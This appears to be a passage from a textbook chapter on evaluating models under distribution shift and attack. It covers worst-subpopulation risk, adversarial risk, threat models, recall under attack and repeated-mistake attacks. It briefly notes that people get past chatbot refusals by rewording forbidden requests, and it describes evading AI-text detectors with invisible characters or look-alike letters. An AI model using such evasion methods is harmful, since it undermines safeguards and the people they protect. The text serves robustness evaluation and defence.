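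Performance can also fall because the mix of cases within a group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this on image datasets by changing the make-up of the smallest groups, such as the species in a group of bird photos. One existing training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change.

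Benchmarks for language models often have no group labels. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, create groups by clustering questions for which a model predicts similar answers with similar probabilities. They calculate a score, HARMONY, for how well the benchmark's average represents the groups. Each group's weight starts as its share of the questions and shrinks the further its accuracy lies from the average. HARMONY is the entropy of the rescaled weights, divided by the maximum possible entropy. It is 0 if one group has all the weight and 1 if all groups have equal weight.

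Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on 36 models and removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy was stable on benchmarks with high HARMONY but shifted significantly on those with low HARMONY. For example, it changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but a lot on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Some of this contrast may come from the study's design, because they removed more questions, up to half, from benchmarks with low HARMONY.

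HARMONY does not measure the worst case, and it can be high even when accuracy on one group is very low. Suppose a test has two groups of equal size, with accuracies of 99% and 9%. Both are equally far from the average of 54%, so they get equal weights and HARMONY is at its maximum of 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using it alongside results for each group, which would show the 9% accuracy.

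### Every subpopulation above a given size

Li and colleagues avoid having to name groups. The evaluator chooses a list of attributes Z, such as age, race and hospital, and a minimum size α. The set then contains every subpopulation, however complicated its description in terms of Z, that makes up at least a share α of the data. Formally, a distribution Q of the attributes belongs to the set if the original distribution P is a mixture of Q and some other distribution Q′:

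P = a × Q + (1 − a) × Q′, with a ≥ α

This means no kind of case can become more than 1/α times as common as it was. Let μ(Z) be the model's average loss on cases with attributes Z. The worst-case subpopulation performance, W(α), is the largest average of μ(Z) over any Q in the set.

To find W(α), the evaluator can rank the cases by μ(Z), highest first, and take them from the top until they make up a share α of the data. No other subpopulation of that size can have a higher average loss, because replacing any of these cases with a lower-ranked one would not raise the average. W(α) is therefore the average of μ(Z) over these cases. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and investors use it to estimate a portfolio's average loss in, say, the worst 5% of outcomes.

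Here are the results for the detector's positives, if Z records whether each one is easy or hard:

| Minimum size α | Share of hard positives in the worst subpopulation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 91% |
| 20% | 50% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 19% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

From α = 10% upwards, the error is 1% + 9%/α. Li and colleagues use an equivalent formula that is easier to estimate from data:

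W(α) = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α

The minimum occurs when η is the loss at the edge of the tail. For α = 20%, that loss is 1%. Only the hard positives have a higher loss, by 90 points, and they make up a tenth of the total. The formula gives 1% + (0.1 × 90%) / 0.2, or 46%, as in the table.

The evaluator still has to choose α. For warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest 5%, because the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older made up that share of the data. An evaluator without such a reference point can set the highest acceptable loss and find α*, the smallest α for which W(α) does not exceed it. If the highest acceptable error is 20%, solving 1% + 9%/α = 20% gives α* = 9/19, or about 0.47. Every subpopulation with at least this share of the positives then has an error of 20% or less. A lower α* is better, and 0.47 is poor because the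 detector exceeds the limit on some subpopulations that contain almost half of the positives.

*SHARP* (2026) applies the tail average to the social harms of language models. It gives each prompt a risk score based on the model's response and reports the average over the worst 5% of prompts.

### Estimating the worst case from one test set

An evaluator can observe the loss on each case, but not μ(Z) directly. Using the individual losses in place of μ(Z) would give a useless answer. The detector missed 50 of the 500 positives in its test, so the worst 10% of individual results are those 50 misses, with an error of 100%.

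Li and colleagues solve this with a two-stage estimate. The evaluator first uses part of the test data to train a second model that predicts the detector's loss from the attributes Z. The evaluator then applies this model to the remaining data and averages the predictions over the α share with the highest predicted losses. To correct for prediction errors, the evaluator adds the average difference between the actual and predicted losses in that share.

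Suppose the second model predicts an error of 80% for hard positives and 2% for easy ones. The estimate for the worst 10% starts at 80%, but the actual error on those cases is 91%, so the correction adds 11 percentage points. The evaluator rotates the parts of the data, as in cross-validation, and averages the results.

If the second model doesn't separate hard positives from easy ones, the cases it ranks highest won't be the worst, and the estimate will usually be too low even after the correction. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even when the second model's own error shrinks more slowly. Their error bounds also grow in proportion to 1/α, so estimates for small subpopulations need much more data.

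### Warfarin doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues tested the method on data from 4,788 warfarin patients. Earlier research had found that linear regression predicted doses at least as well on average as more complex methods. They wanted to know whether this was also true for the patients whose doses were hardest to predict, so they compared linear regression with three other common methods. Linear regression matched the others even for the worst 5% of patients, but all four did badly on those patients, with losses up to six times the average.

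Their other experiment was about choosing between four image classifiers that identify 62 kinds of land use in satellite photos. All four were about 60% accurate on photos from 2002 to 2013. Li and colleagues estimated W(α) from these photos, using attributes such as location, year and cloud cover, and then tested the classifiers on photos from 2016 to 2018. The loss was cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability.

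| Classifier | Average loss, older photos | Accuracy, older photos | Accuracy, newer photos | Accuracy, newer photos of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

A developer who chose by average loss on the older photos would have picked DenseNet IRM. CLIP WiSE-FT had the best worst-case results and was the most accurate on the newer photos, both overall and in Africa, where all the classifiers did worst.

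However, the comparison was partly artificial. CLIP WiSE-FT originally had an average loss of about 1.6, the lowest of the four, and Li and colleagues raised it to match the highest by rescaling the model's confidence. Without this change, choosing by average loss would have led to the same classifier. If the rescaling made the model less confident, it would also have reduced the model's largest losses and so improved its tail average.

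### The choice of attributes and the missing cases

W(α) can be very different for the same detector and the same data, depending on the attributes in Z. These are the errors on the detector's positives for three choices:

| Attributes in Z | Worst 10% | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the detector's errors | 10% | 10% |
| Whether the positive is easy or hard | 91% | 46% |
| The full input and its label | 100% | 50% |

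The useful attributes for defining subpopulations are those whose mix might change. If the attributes are unrelated to the errors, every subpopulation looks average, and if they describe each case completely, the worst subpopulation is just a collection of mistakes. In the satellite study, adding the true land-use class to the attributes Z made the worst-case loss much higher for every classifier, because some classes are harder to recognize than others.

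Like reweighting, this method can't make up for cases missing from the data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model would do in intensive care, where events occur that never happen in an emergency department. If the detector's test set had no hard positives, the detector's worst-case error would be 1% for every α, and it would look extremely robust.

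### Every distribution within a set distance

Evaluators can also define the set as all distributions within some distance of the original. A common measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(Q, P) = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²]

where Q/P is how many times as common a kind of case is under Q as under P. If the share of hard positives rises from 10% to q, the divergence is (q − 0.1)² / 0.09. With a limit of 1, the share can rise to 40%, which gives an error of 37%.

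A minimum subpopulation size of 25% gives the same error, since it lets hard positives become four times as common. But the two sets differ on rarer cases. If one kind of case makes up 0.01% of the data, the subpopulation set lets its share rise only to 0.04%, while the chi-squared set lets it rise to about 1%.

Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the subpopulation set is also a distance set, if distance is defined as the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event's probability increases. But α is easier to interpret than a limit on chi-squared divergence, because a hospital can decide whether it cares about groups as small as 5% of its patients but would struggle to say which divergence is acceptable.

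The main objection to large sets is that the worst distribution in them may never occur in practice. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* warns that training against a distance set can make models too pessimistic by optimizing them for implausible distributions. In an example using income data from *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 55% and a worst-group accuracy of 8%. Training against a distance set lowered these to 52% and 3%, whereas training against named groups raised them to 70% and 56%.

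Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative when some cases are naturally similar. It ranks cases by loss without accounting for their similarity, so the worst subpopulation may combine cases that would never become more common together.

### Letting only part of the distribution shift

Subbaswamy and colleagues respond to this problem by holding part of the distribution fixed. The evaluator divides the variables into those whose distribution must stay the same, those that may shift, and the rest. The original distribution is then a product of three factors:

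P(fixed) × P(shifting | fixed) × P(rest | fixed, shifting)

Only the middle factor may change. For example, an evaluator might want to know what would happen if doctors ordered a certain blood test more or less often for patients with the same ages and medical histories. Test orders may then shift, while ages and medical histories stay fixed. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a real diagnostic model, the worst case had a very different age distribution from the original if all patient features could shift, but the same age distribution if only test orders could.

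This can make the worst case much milder. Suppose half of the detector's positives come from a clinic where 20% are hard, and half from a second clinic where none are. Without restrictions, the worst 10% of positives are the hard ones, which all come from the first clinic and have an error of 91%. If the mix of clinics is fixed, the worst subpopulation has to include 10% of the positives from each clinic. The error is then 91% at the first clinic and 1% at the second, or 46% overall.

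Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind the estimator contains a mistake and that the estimator does not fully correct for first-stage errors.

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the worst case can still be implausible. In their simulation, doctors order a laboratory test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If only test orders may shift and the minimum subpopulation size is below 27%, in the worst case doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

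Their alternative is to limit how far the log-odds of each event can move. For example, raising the log-odds of testing by 1 for everyone would increase the testing rate to 88% for sick patients and 50% for healthy ones. The evaluator can also limit how differently the rates change for the two groups.

Thams and colleagues applied this approach to a model that classifies gender from computer-generated faces. They varied how common attributes such as baldness and lipstick were among men and women of different ages. The worst small shift they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%, and none of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced it as much. When they quadrupled the limit on the shift, accuracy fell by 23 points on average. The evaluator therefore has to judge how large a shift is realistic. Thams and colleagues also warn that the result may give false confidence if the set of shifts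 considered leaves out important changes that do happen.

### The worst shift for a decision

Even a realistic set of test distributions can lead to the wrong worst case if the loss function doesn't reflect how people use the model. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with a limited supply of a treatment and two types of patients. The model predicts outcomes badly for the first type, but these patients almost never need the treatment. It predicts moderately well for the second type, whose needs vary a lot. Accuracy is lowest when most patients are of the first type, but the errors then do little harm because there is enough treatment for everyone who needs it. The hospital makes worse decisions when most patients are of the second type, even though the model is more accurate.

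Ren and colleagues used US census data to compare the worst distribution shift for a model's accuracy with the worst shift for decisions based on its predictions. In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and a decision-maker used the predictions to allocate a fixed number of places in an assistance programme to people with low incomes. Among shifts within a set distance, the worst one for accuracy caused, on average, only 14% of the allocation loss caused by the worst one for allocation, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have underestimated the worst-case allocation loss.

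### No limit on the test distribution

If the test distribution can be anything, a model that always has to answer can't have a useful guarantee. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows that a guarantee becomes possible if the model may abstain and sees the unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer. The test inputs can be completely different from the training data, whereas most research on attacks considers only small changes to ordinary inputs.

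Let P be the distribution of the training inputs and Q any test distribution. The guarantee limits two error terms:

- the error on Q, which is the probability that the model answers a test input and gets it wrong
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that it abstains on an ordinary input

A model can bring either term to zero by always abstaining or never abstaining, but keeping both low is difficult. The guarantee sets no fixed limit on abstentions on Q, because the model may need to abstain on every test input if all of them are unfamiliar.

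The algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier that fits the training data perfectly. It then searches for another classifier of the same kind that agrees with the original on all the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. The model will abstain wherever the two disagree. Rejectron repeats the search on the remaining test inputs and stops when no alternative disagrees with the original on more than a small share ε of the test inputs.

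This works as long as the true labelling rule belongs to the kind of classifier being searched, because it is then one of the alternatives. If the original classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search would continue. The rejection rate on P is low because the model never abstains on a training input, and new inputs from P resemble the training inputs.

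With n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, both terms are at most on the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a kind of classifier is by the largest number of inputs that such classifiers can label in every possible way. When P and Q are the same, the usual error rate is on the order of d/n, which shrinks much faster as n grows. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, d/n is 0.01% and √(d/n) is 1%.

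The theorem's full formula gives a weaker guarantee because it includes constants and logarithms. For the same d and n, it guarantees with 95% probability that the model abstains on at most 10% of ordinary inputs and answers at most 20% of test inputs wrongly. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some kinds of classifiers, no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

In practice, a simpler method may be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on an equal mix of lower-case and capital letters. They trained another model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and had the classifier abstain on inputs that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it abstained mostly on capitals and made few errors on the rest.

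The guarantee assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, which rules out concept shift, and that some classifier of the chosen kind fits the data perfectly. If the best such classifier has an error of 1% on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee to keep both the error on Q and the rejection rate on P below about 3.5%. The model also has to see many test inputs before it answers, which suits a platform that reviews images once a day better than a hospital that needs an immediate answer for each patient. A detector that abstained on every hard positive would make no mistakes on them, but people would then have to check those cases.

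## When an attacker alters inputs or repeats a mistake

An attacker can alter individual inputs as well as the mix of inputs a model receives. A spammer misspells the words that a filter checks for, and a malware author rewrites a program until it gets past the detector. Before measuring how well a model withstands such changes, an evaluator has to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Security researchers call this statement a threat model. The set of input changes it allows is the perturbation set.

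### Adversarial risk and robust accuracy

Let S(x) be all the inputs that the attacker can turn x into, including x itself. The adversarial risk of a model f is

R_adv(f) = E[the largest loss(f(x′), Y) for any x′ in S(X)]

To compute it, an evaluator would draw a test example, find the allowed change that raises the loss most, record that loss, and average over many examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained models to minimize this quantity and also used it to test them in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trace the idea back to Wald.

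Under zero-one loss, a model gets credit for an example only if no allowed change to the input makes its answer wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that meet this standard, and it equals one minus the adversarial risk. In practice, evaluators report the share of examples the model answered correctly under every change they tried, which overestimates robust accuracy if their search for harmful changes was weak.

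The running detector is right on 925 of its 1,000 unaltered test cases, so its clean accuracy is 92.5%. Suppose an attacker can find a harmful change for 300 of those 925. Robust accuracy is then 625 / 1,000, or 62.5%, and adversarial risk is 37.5%.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of originally right answers that the attack overturns. Here it is 300 / 925, or 32.4%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, give the relation between the two:

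robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

A poor model can therefore have a low attack success rate. If a second detector has a clean accuracy of 60% and attacks on it succeed only 20% of the time, its robust accuracy is 48%, well below the first detector's.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Some require only that the model changes its answer, some that it is wrong about the altered input, and some that its answer differs from the original input's label. These definitions give nearly the same results for an accurate model and small changes, but they differ when a change is large enough to alter the correct label. If an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8 and the model's answer changes from "3" to "8", the attack succeeds under the first and third definitions but not the second, because the model is right about the new image. The formula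 for adversarial risk uses the original label, so the perturbation set should contain only changes that leave the correct answer the same.

Evaluators of image models often let an attacker change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, such as 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is a limit on the max norm of the change. Other evaluators limit the Euclidean length of the change or the number of pixels that differ.

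### An average over starting points

Goodfellow points out that adversarial risk is "not truly worst case". The attacker chooses the most harmful change, but chance still chooses the input that the attacker starts from. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set adversarial risk beside ordinary risk and worst-case risk, the highest loss on any input that the test distribution can produce. For the running detector, the three values are:

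| Measure | Who chooses the starting input | Who chooses the change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | Chance | Nobody | 7.5% |
| Adversarial risk | Chance | The attacker | 37.5% |
| Worst-case risk | The attacker | The attacker | 100% |

Uesato and colleagues study adversarial risk because worst-case risk is hard to compute for most loss functions. An evaluator would have to search every possible input and know the right answer to each. If the perturbation set is small, the search stays close to a test example and that example's label still applies. Adversarial risk can't exceed worst-case risk, so a high value shows that the worst case is bad too, but the worst case can still be bad when the value is low.

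### Why random noise misses the worst change

It might seem that an evaluator could estimate adversarial risk by adding random noise to each test example many times. A simple classifier shows why this fails. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and calculates a score,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

The model flags a case if the score is above zero. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.03.

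The attacker lowers the score as much as possible by subtracting 0.03 from every input with a positive weight and adding 0.03 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, and together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.0003 = 0.3. A case with a score of 0.2 drops to −0.1 and is no longer flagged.

If the signs of the changes are random, each change is as likely to raise the score by 0.0003 as to lower it, and most cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 0.0003 × √1,000, or about 0.0095. The case with a score of 0.2 is 21 standard deviations from the boundary, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that random signs move it across is less than one in 10⁹⁶. An evaluator could try a billion random changes on this case without finding a failure, although the attacker can compute a successful change directly from the weights.

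The aligned change moves the score 0.3 / 0.0095 ≈ 32 times as far as a typical random one. This ratio is √1,000, the square root of the number of inputs, because the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random effect grows only with its square root. The ratio is smaller if the weights are unequal. If one input carried almost all the weight, a random change would move the score nearly as far as the aligned one.

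In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this reasoning to explain why tiny changes fool image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the most harmful direction, the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read such images because the originals are almost entirely black or white.

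Training on random noise also gave little protection against attacks. In the same study, an ordinary neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Two networks trained on randomly altered digits misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, whereas a similar network trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9%. Training on attacked examples, called adversarial training, is now a standard defence.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity by computing exactly where a network's output stops being linear. It found significant non-linearity even within a small change of the input, and more in the attacker's direction than in random directions. The 1,000-input example therefore shows how noise can miss the worst change, but it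 does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around an input, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful change, where d is the number of values in the input. This holds even if the model's output is far from linear on either side of the boundary. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √d is about 400.

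They also predicted that an attacker who can search only m randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. In tests on four combinations of image network and dataset, the average measured length was within 10% of this prediction, even when m was only 1% of d. At 1%, the attacker needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one. Noise that is mostly random can therefore be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

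More inputs also seem to make attacks easier in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photos to four sizes, trained 192 networks and measured how large a change an attack needed to succeed 90% of the time. Attacks on larger images tended to need smaller changes per pixel. For one adversarially trained network that classified photos of vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel fell from 2.6% of the brightness range at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.5% at 400 × 400. The study did not establish whether this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from how people design neural networks.

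### What attackers can change

Limits on the size of a change are convenient for mathematics, but attackers may face quite different limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five kinds of freedom:

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can see the difference | They found no convincing example |
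| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Harmless-sounding audio that makes a voice assistant unlock a door |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

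In the boxing example, the attacker has to start from that match, but the changes don't need to be subtle, because viewers who want a free stream will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border. A spammer has even more freedom, because any message that delivers the advertisement will do. Averaging over random starting points makes sense for attackers who have to work with a given input, but less so for a spammer, who can choose the starting point or write a message from scratch.

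A threat model also has to state what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. The order of moves matters too. If attackers must commit to a method before the developer builds the model, the developer can train on examples of the attack. If the model comes first, attackers can tailor their inputs to it.

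Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random test example and may change it only slightly, as measured by a norm. They argue that these rules match few real threats. They looked for a product or service that an attacker could harm only with an invisible change, and found none.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to see but is a large change in most norms. Two images at the same Euclidean distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

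Real attackers often have an easier option than subtly altering an input. Papers on self-driving cars often describe an attacker who adds a subtle pattern to a stop sign so that the car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

Gilmer and colleagues showed how little protection a defence against small changes may give by attacking a handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, which was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Within that limit, the classifier was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks its developers tried. When Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving the digits easy to read, its accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across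 the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause a mistake.

The main reply is that small-norm sets were meant as a tractable test problem. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had hoped that a solution to this simple problem would carry over to harder ones. The advantage of this problem is that each altered input keeps the label of the test example it came from, so evaluators can score millions of new inputs without having anyone label them. Carlini and colleagues accept that the rules are highly limited and that passing such a test doesn't show robustness to realistic attacks. But they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

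Gilmer and colleagues answer that researchers have not found the solution they hoped for. The best defences train directly against the chosen norm and don't seem to work against other attacks. The test problem is also harder to evaluate than it looks. Computing the exact answer is intractable in general, and later work showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

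A newer study of malware detection supports part of each view. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked the same detector in two ways. The first attack used full access to the model to make small-norm changes to the numbers that describe each program, and it succeeded 100% of the time. The second used only the detector's scores and altered the programs themselves while keeping them working, by rerouting function calls through added code and inserting instructions that do nothing. It succeeded 13% of the time.

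The small-norm test correctly indicated a weakness but greatly overstated how often the more realistic attack would succeed. Some of the gap arose because the two attackers knew different things. The test was also a poor guide to defences, because training against either attack gave no protection against the other.

### Recall under attack

Malware authors want a malware detector to miss their programs, but they have no reason to make it raise false alarms about other people's software. Robust accuracy measured with attacks on every test case therefore counts mistakes that nobody is trying to cause.

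When attackers control only the positives, recall under attack at a fixed false positive rate is a more useful figure. The evaluator sets the detector's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of unaltered negatives, such as 1%. The attacker then alters the positives, and the evaluator measures the share of them that the detector still flags at that threshold.

The detector in the running example catches 450 of the 500 positives in its test. If attackers can alter 360 of those 450 so that the detector misses them, recall falls from 90% to 90 / 500, or 18%. The detector still raises 25 false alarms, so precision on this test falls from 94.7% to 90 / 115, or 78.3%.

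The evaluator has to use the same threshold for unaltered and altered cases. If the evaluator chose a new one after seeing the attack, the result would apply only to a detector whose developer had known about the attack in advance. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text, reuses one threshold for clean and attacked texts. It also reports recall at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, because a moderation service that checks many texts has to keep false accusations rare.

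Recall under attack can also show that a defence makes a detector miss more malware, which may not be clear from the attack success rate. Li, Akil and Bertino's detector learns from older malware with many labels and newer malware with few. Training on altered versions of the newer malware reduced the success rate of the program-altering attack from 13% to 5.1% and left recall on unaltered malware about the same. Altering the older malware as well lowered the success rate further, to 3.2%, but reduced malware detection by 32–44% and multiplied the training time by about 77.

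Suppose a detector's clean recall is 90% and an attack makes it miss 5.1% of the inputs it would otherwise catch. Its recall under attack is 0.90 × 0.949, or 85%. If another defence lowers the attack success rate to 3.2% but cuts clean recall to 54%, recall under attack is only 52%, so a developer who compared only attack success rates would choose the worse detector.

A fixed false positive rate means something only as long as nobody alters the negatives. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this for detectors of AI-written text. It set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts and then altered the human texts too. These are the resulting false positive rates for five of the detectors:

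| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Look-alike letters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 1% | 14% | 0% | 62% |
| FDG-gpt2 | 1% | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| LogLik | 1% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| RoBERTa | 1% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| RADAR | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Some writers paraphrase their own work with software without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone could also insert invisible characters into another person's essay to get its author accused of cheating. An evaluator who attacked only the AI-written texts would miss both problems. Before relying on recall under attack, the evaluator has to ask who could alter the human-written texts and whether they have any reason to.

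### The test set attack

All the measures so far count each test case once, so they don't capture the damage an attacker can do by making the model repeat a mistake. In the simplest such attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered examples until the model gets one wrong, then repeats that example.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same input and has an error rate of r on ordinary examples. Each new example exposes a mistake with probability r, so the search takes 1/r tries on average. If the attacker can submit m inputs in total, about m − 1/r remain after the search, and the model gets all of them wrong. The error rate under attack is therefore approximately

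(m − 1/r) / m = 1 − 1/(rm)

Goodfellow gives the example of an image classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who submits 10,000 inputs. The attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries on average and repeats it for the remaining 9,950, so about 99.5% of the answers are wrong. The detector in the running example has a 7.5% error rate, so finding a mistake takes about 13 tries. An attacker who wants it to miss a positive case needs about ten, because it misses 10% of positives.

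The approximation works only if 1/r is much smaller than m. It subtracts the average length of the search, but some attackers find a mistake early, and others use up all their tries without finding one. The exact expected error rate is

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − r)ᵐ) / (rm)

The two formulas agree for ordinary classifiers and diverge for very accurate ones. These are the results for 10,000 inputs:

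| Ordinary error rate r | Approximate error under attack | Exact error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0% | 37% |
| 0.001% | No meaningful value | 5% |

Goodfellow used the approximation to estimate that a classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly 0.01% to keep its error rate under attack to 5%. The exact formula gives a rate about ten times lower. Goodfellow thinks that for many tasks even the best possible classifier has an error rate above 0.01%. If so, no classifier with fixed answers could be secure against this attack on those tasks.

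Adversarial training doesn't help against an attacker who repeats a mistake the model makes on an ordinary example, because it generally doesn't reduce the error rate on such examples and often increases it. A proof that small changes to an input can't alter a model's right answers doesn't help either, since this attacker isn't relying on small changes.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by altering each example before submitting it. The average number of starting points needed to find a mistake is then one divided by the adversarial risk. That is fewer than three when the adversarial risk is 37.5%, and only about 100 even for a model with a robust accuracy of 99%. Under this threat model, robust accuracy measures how long the attacker has to search but gives little indication of how much damage follows.

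An attacker can search for a mistake and repeat it in some situations but not others. Goodfellow describes a guarded building that uses face recognition to admit people on a list, and intruders who wear glasses with printed patterns to fool it. If they have to test the glasses at the door, each failure may lead to an arrest. The share of people who could get in with the right glasses is then a good measure of the risk, and a low share discourages attempts. If the intruders can buy a copy of the system, they can test it at home until they find a person and a pair of glasses that work every time. A low share would then only make it harder to find a suitable recruit.

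A detector of faked photos is much more exposed. A propagandist can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector passes, and spread one of those widely. Usually any image will do, as long as it damages the politician they are targeting. The detector's approval may even make the image more convincing than if there were no detector. People attack chatbots in a similar way, by rewording a forbidden request until one version works.

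### Fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to find

Gilmer and colleagues disagreed among themselves about what developers should do. The main text of their paper argues that when attackers' goals and limits are uncertain, a model that makes mistakes on a larger volume of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. It concludes that developers should reduce errors on both ordinary and randomly altered examples, and should assume that any defence that increases test error makes a system less secure.

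Goodfellow dissented in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that security depends on how easily attackers can find a mistake, whether the same mistake works on other models, and how reliably they can repeat it. In Goodfellow's view, the volume of errors is usually irrelevant.

The 1,000-input classifier illustrates this view. For the case with a score of 0.2, fewer than one in 10⁹⁶ of the random sign patterns cause an error, yet anyone who knows the weights can calculate one that does. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

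But the same experiment also gives some support to the other side, because the networks were already close to the best robustness possible at their level of test error. The only way to make them much more robust was to reduce that error. Nobody has shown that the link is this tight for real images.

Much of the disagreement depends on how the attacker searches. The error rate determines how long the search takes for an attacker who tries inputs blindly, but it matters much less for one who can calculate a harmful input or reuse one that worked on another model. Goodfellow's later paper adds that even a blind search is short at the error rates of current models, and that the attacker can then repeat the mistake for as long as the model stays in use.

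A limit on the number of tries makes the error rate matter more. The probability of finding at least one mistake in q tries is 1 − (1 − r)^q, where r is the error rate. If a website bans each account after ten tries, an attacker with one account succeeds 18% of the time when the error rate is 2%, but only 2% of the time when it is 0.2%. The same tenfold reduction would hardly slow an attacker with 10,000 tries. The limit doesn't help if the attacker can open new accounts freely or test a copy of the model offline.

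Randomizing a model's answers gives limited protection against an attacker who can repeat inputs. If the model picks its answer at random, with fixed probabilities for each input, the attacker can track which inputs fail most often and repeat the worst one. If any input has a wrong answer that is more likely than the right one, the error rate under a long attack will still exceed 50%.

Goodfellow therefore recommends models that keep changing after release, so that a mistake an attacker has found may stop working. How much this helps depends on how often the model changes and how many mistakes the versions share. Suppose a new version with unrelated mistakes replaces the classifier with a 2% error rate after every 100 inputs. The attacker has to start the search again each time, and the expected error rate under attack falls from 99.5% to 57%. With a new version for every input, it would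 be 2%, the same as without an attack.

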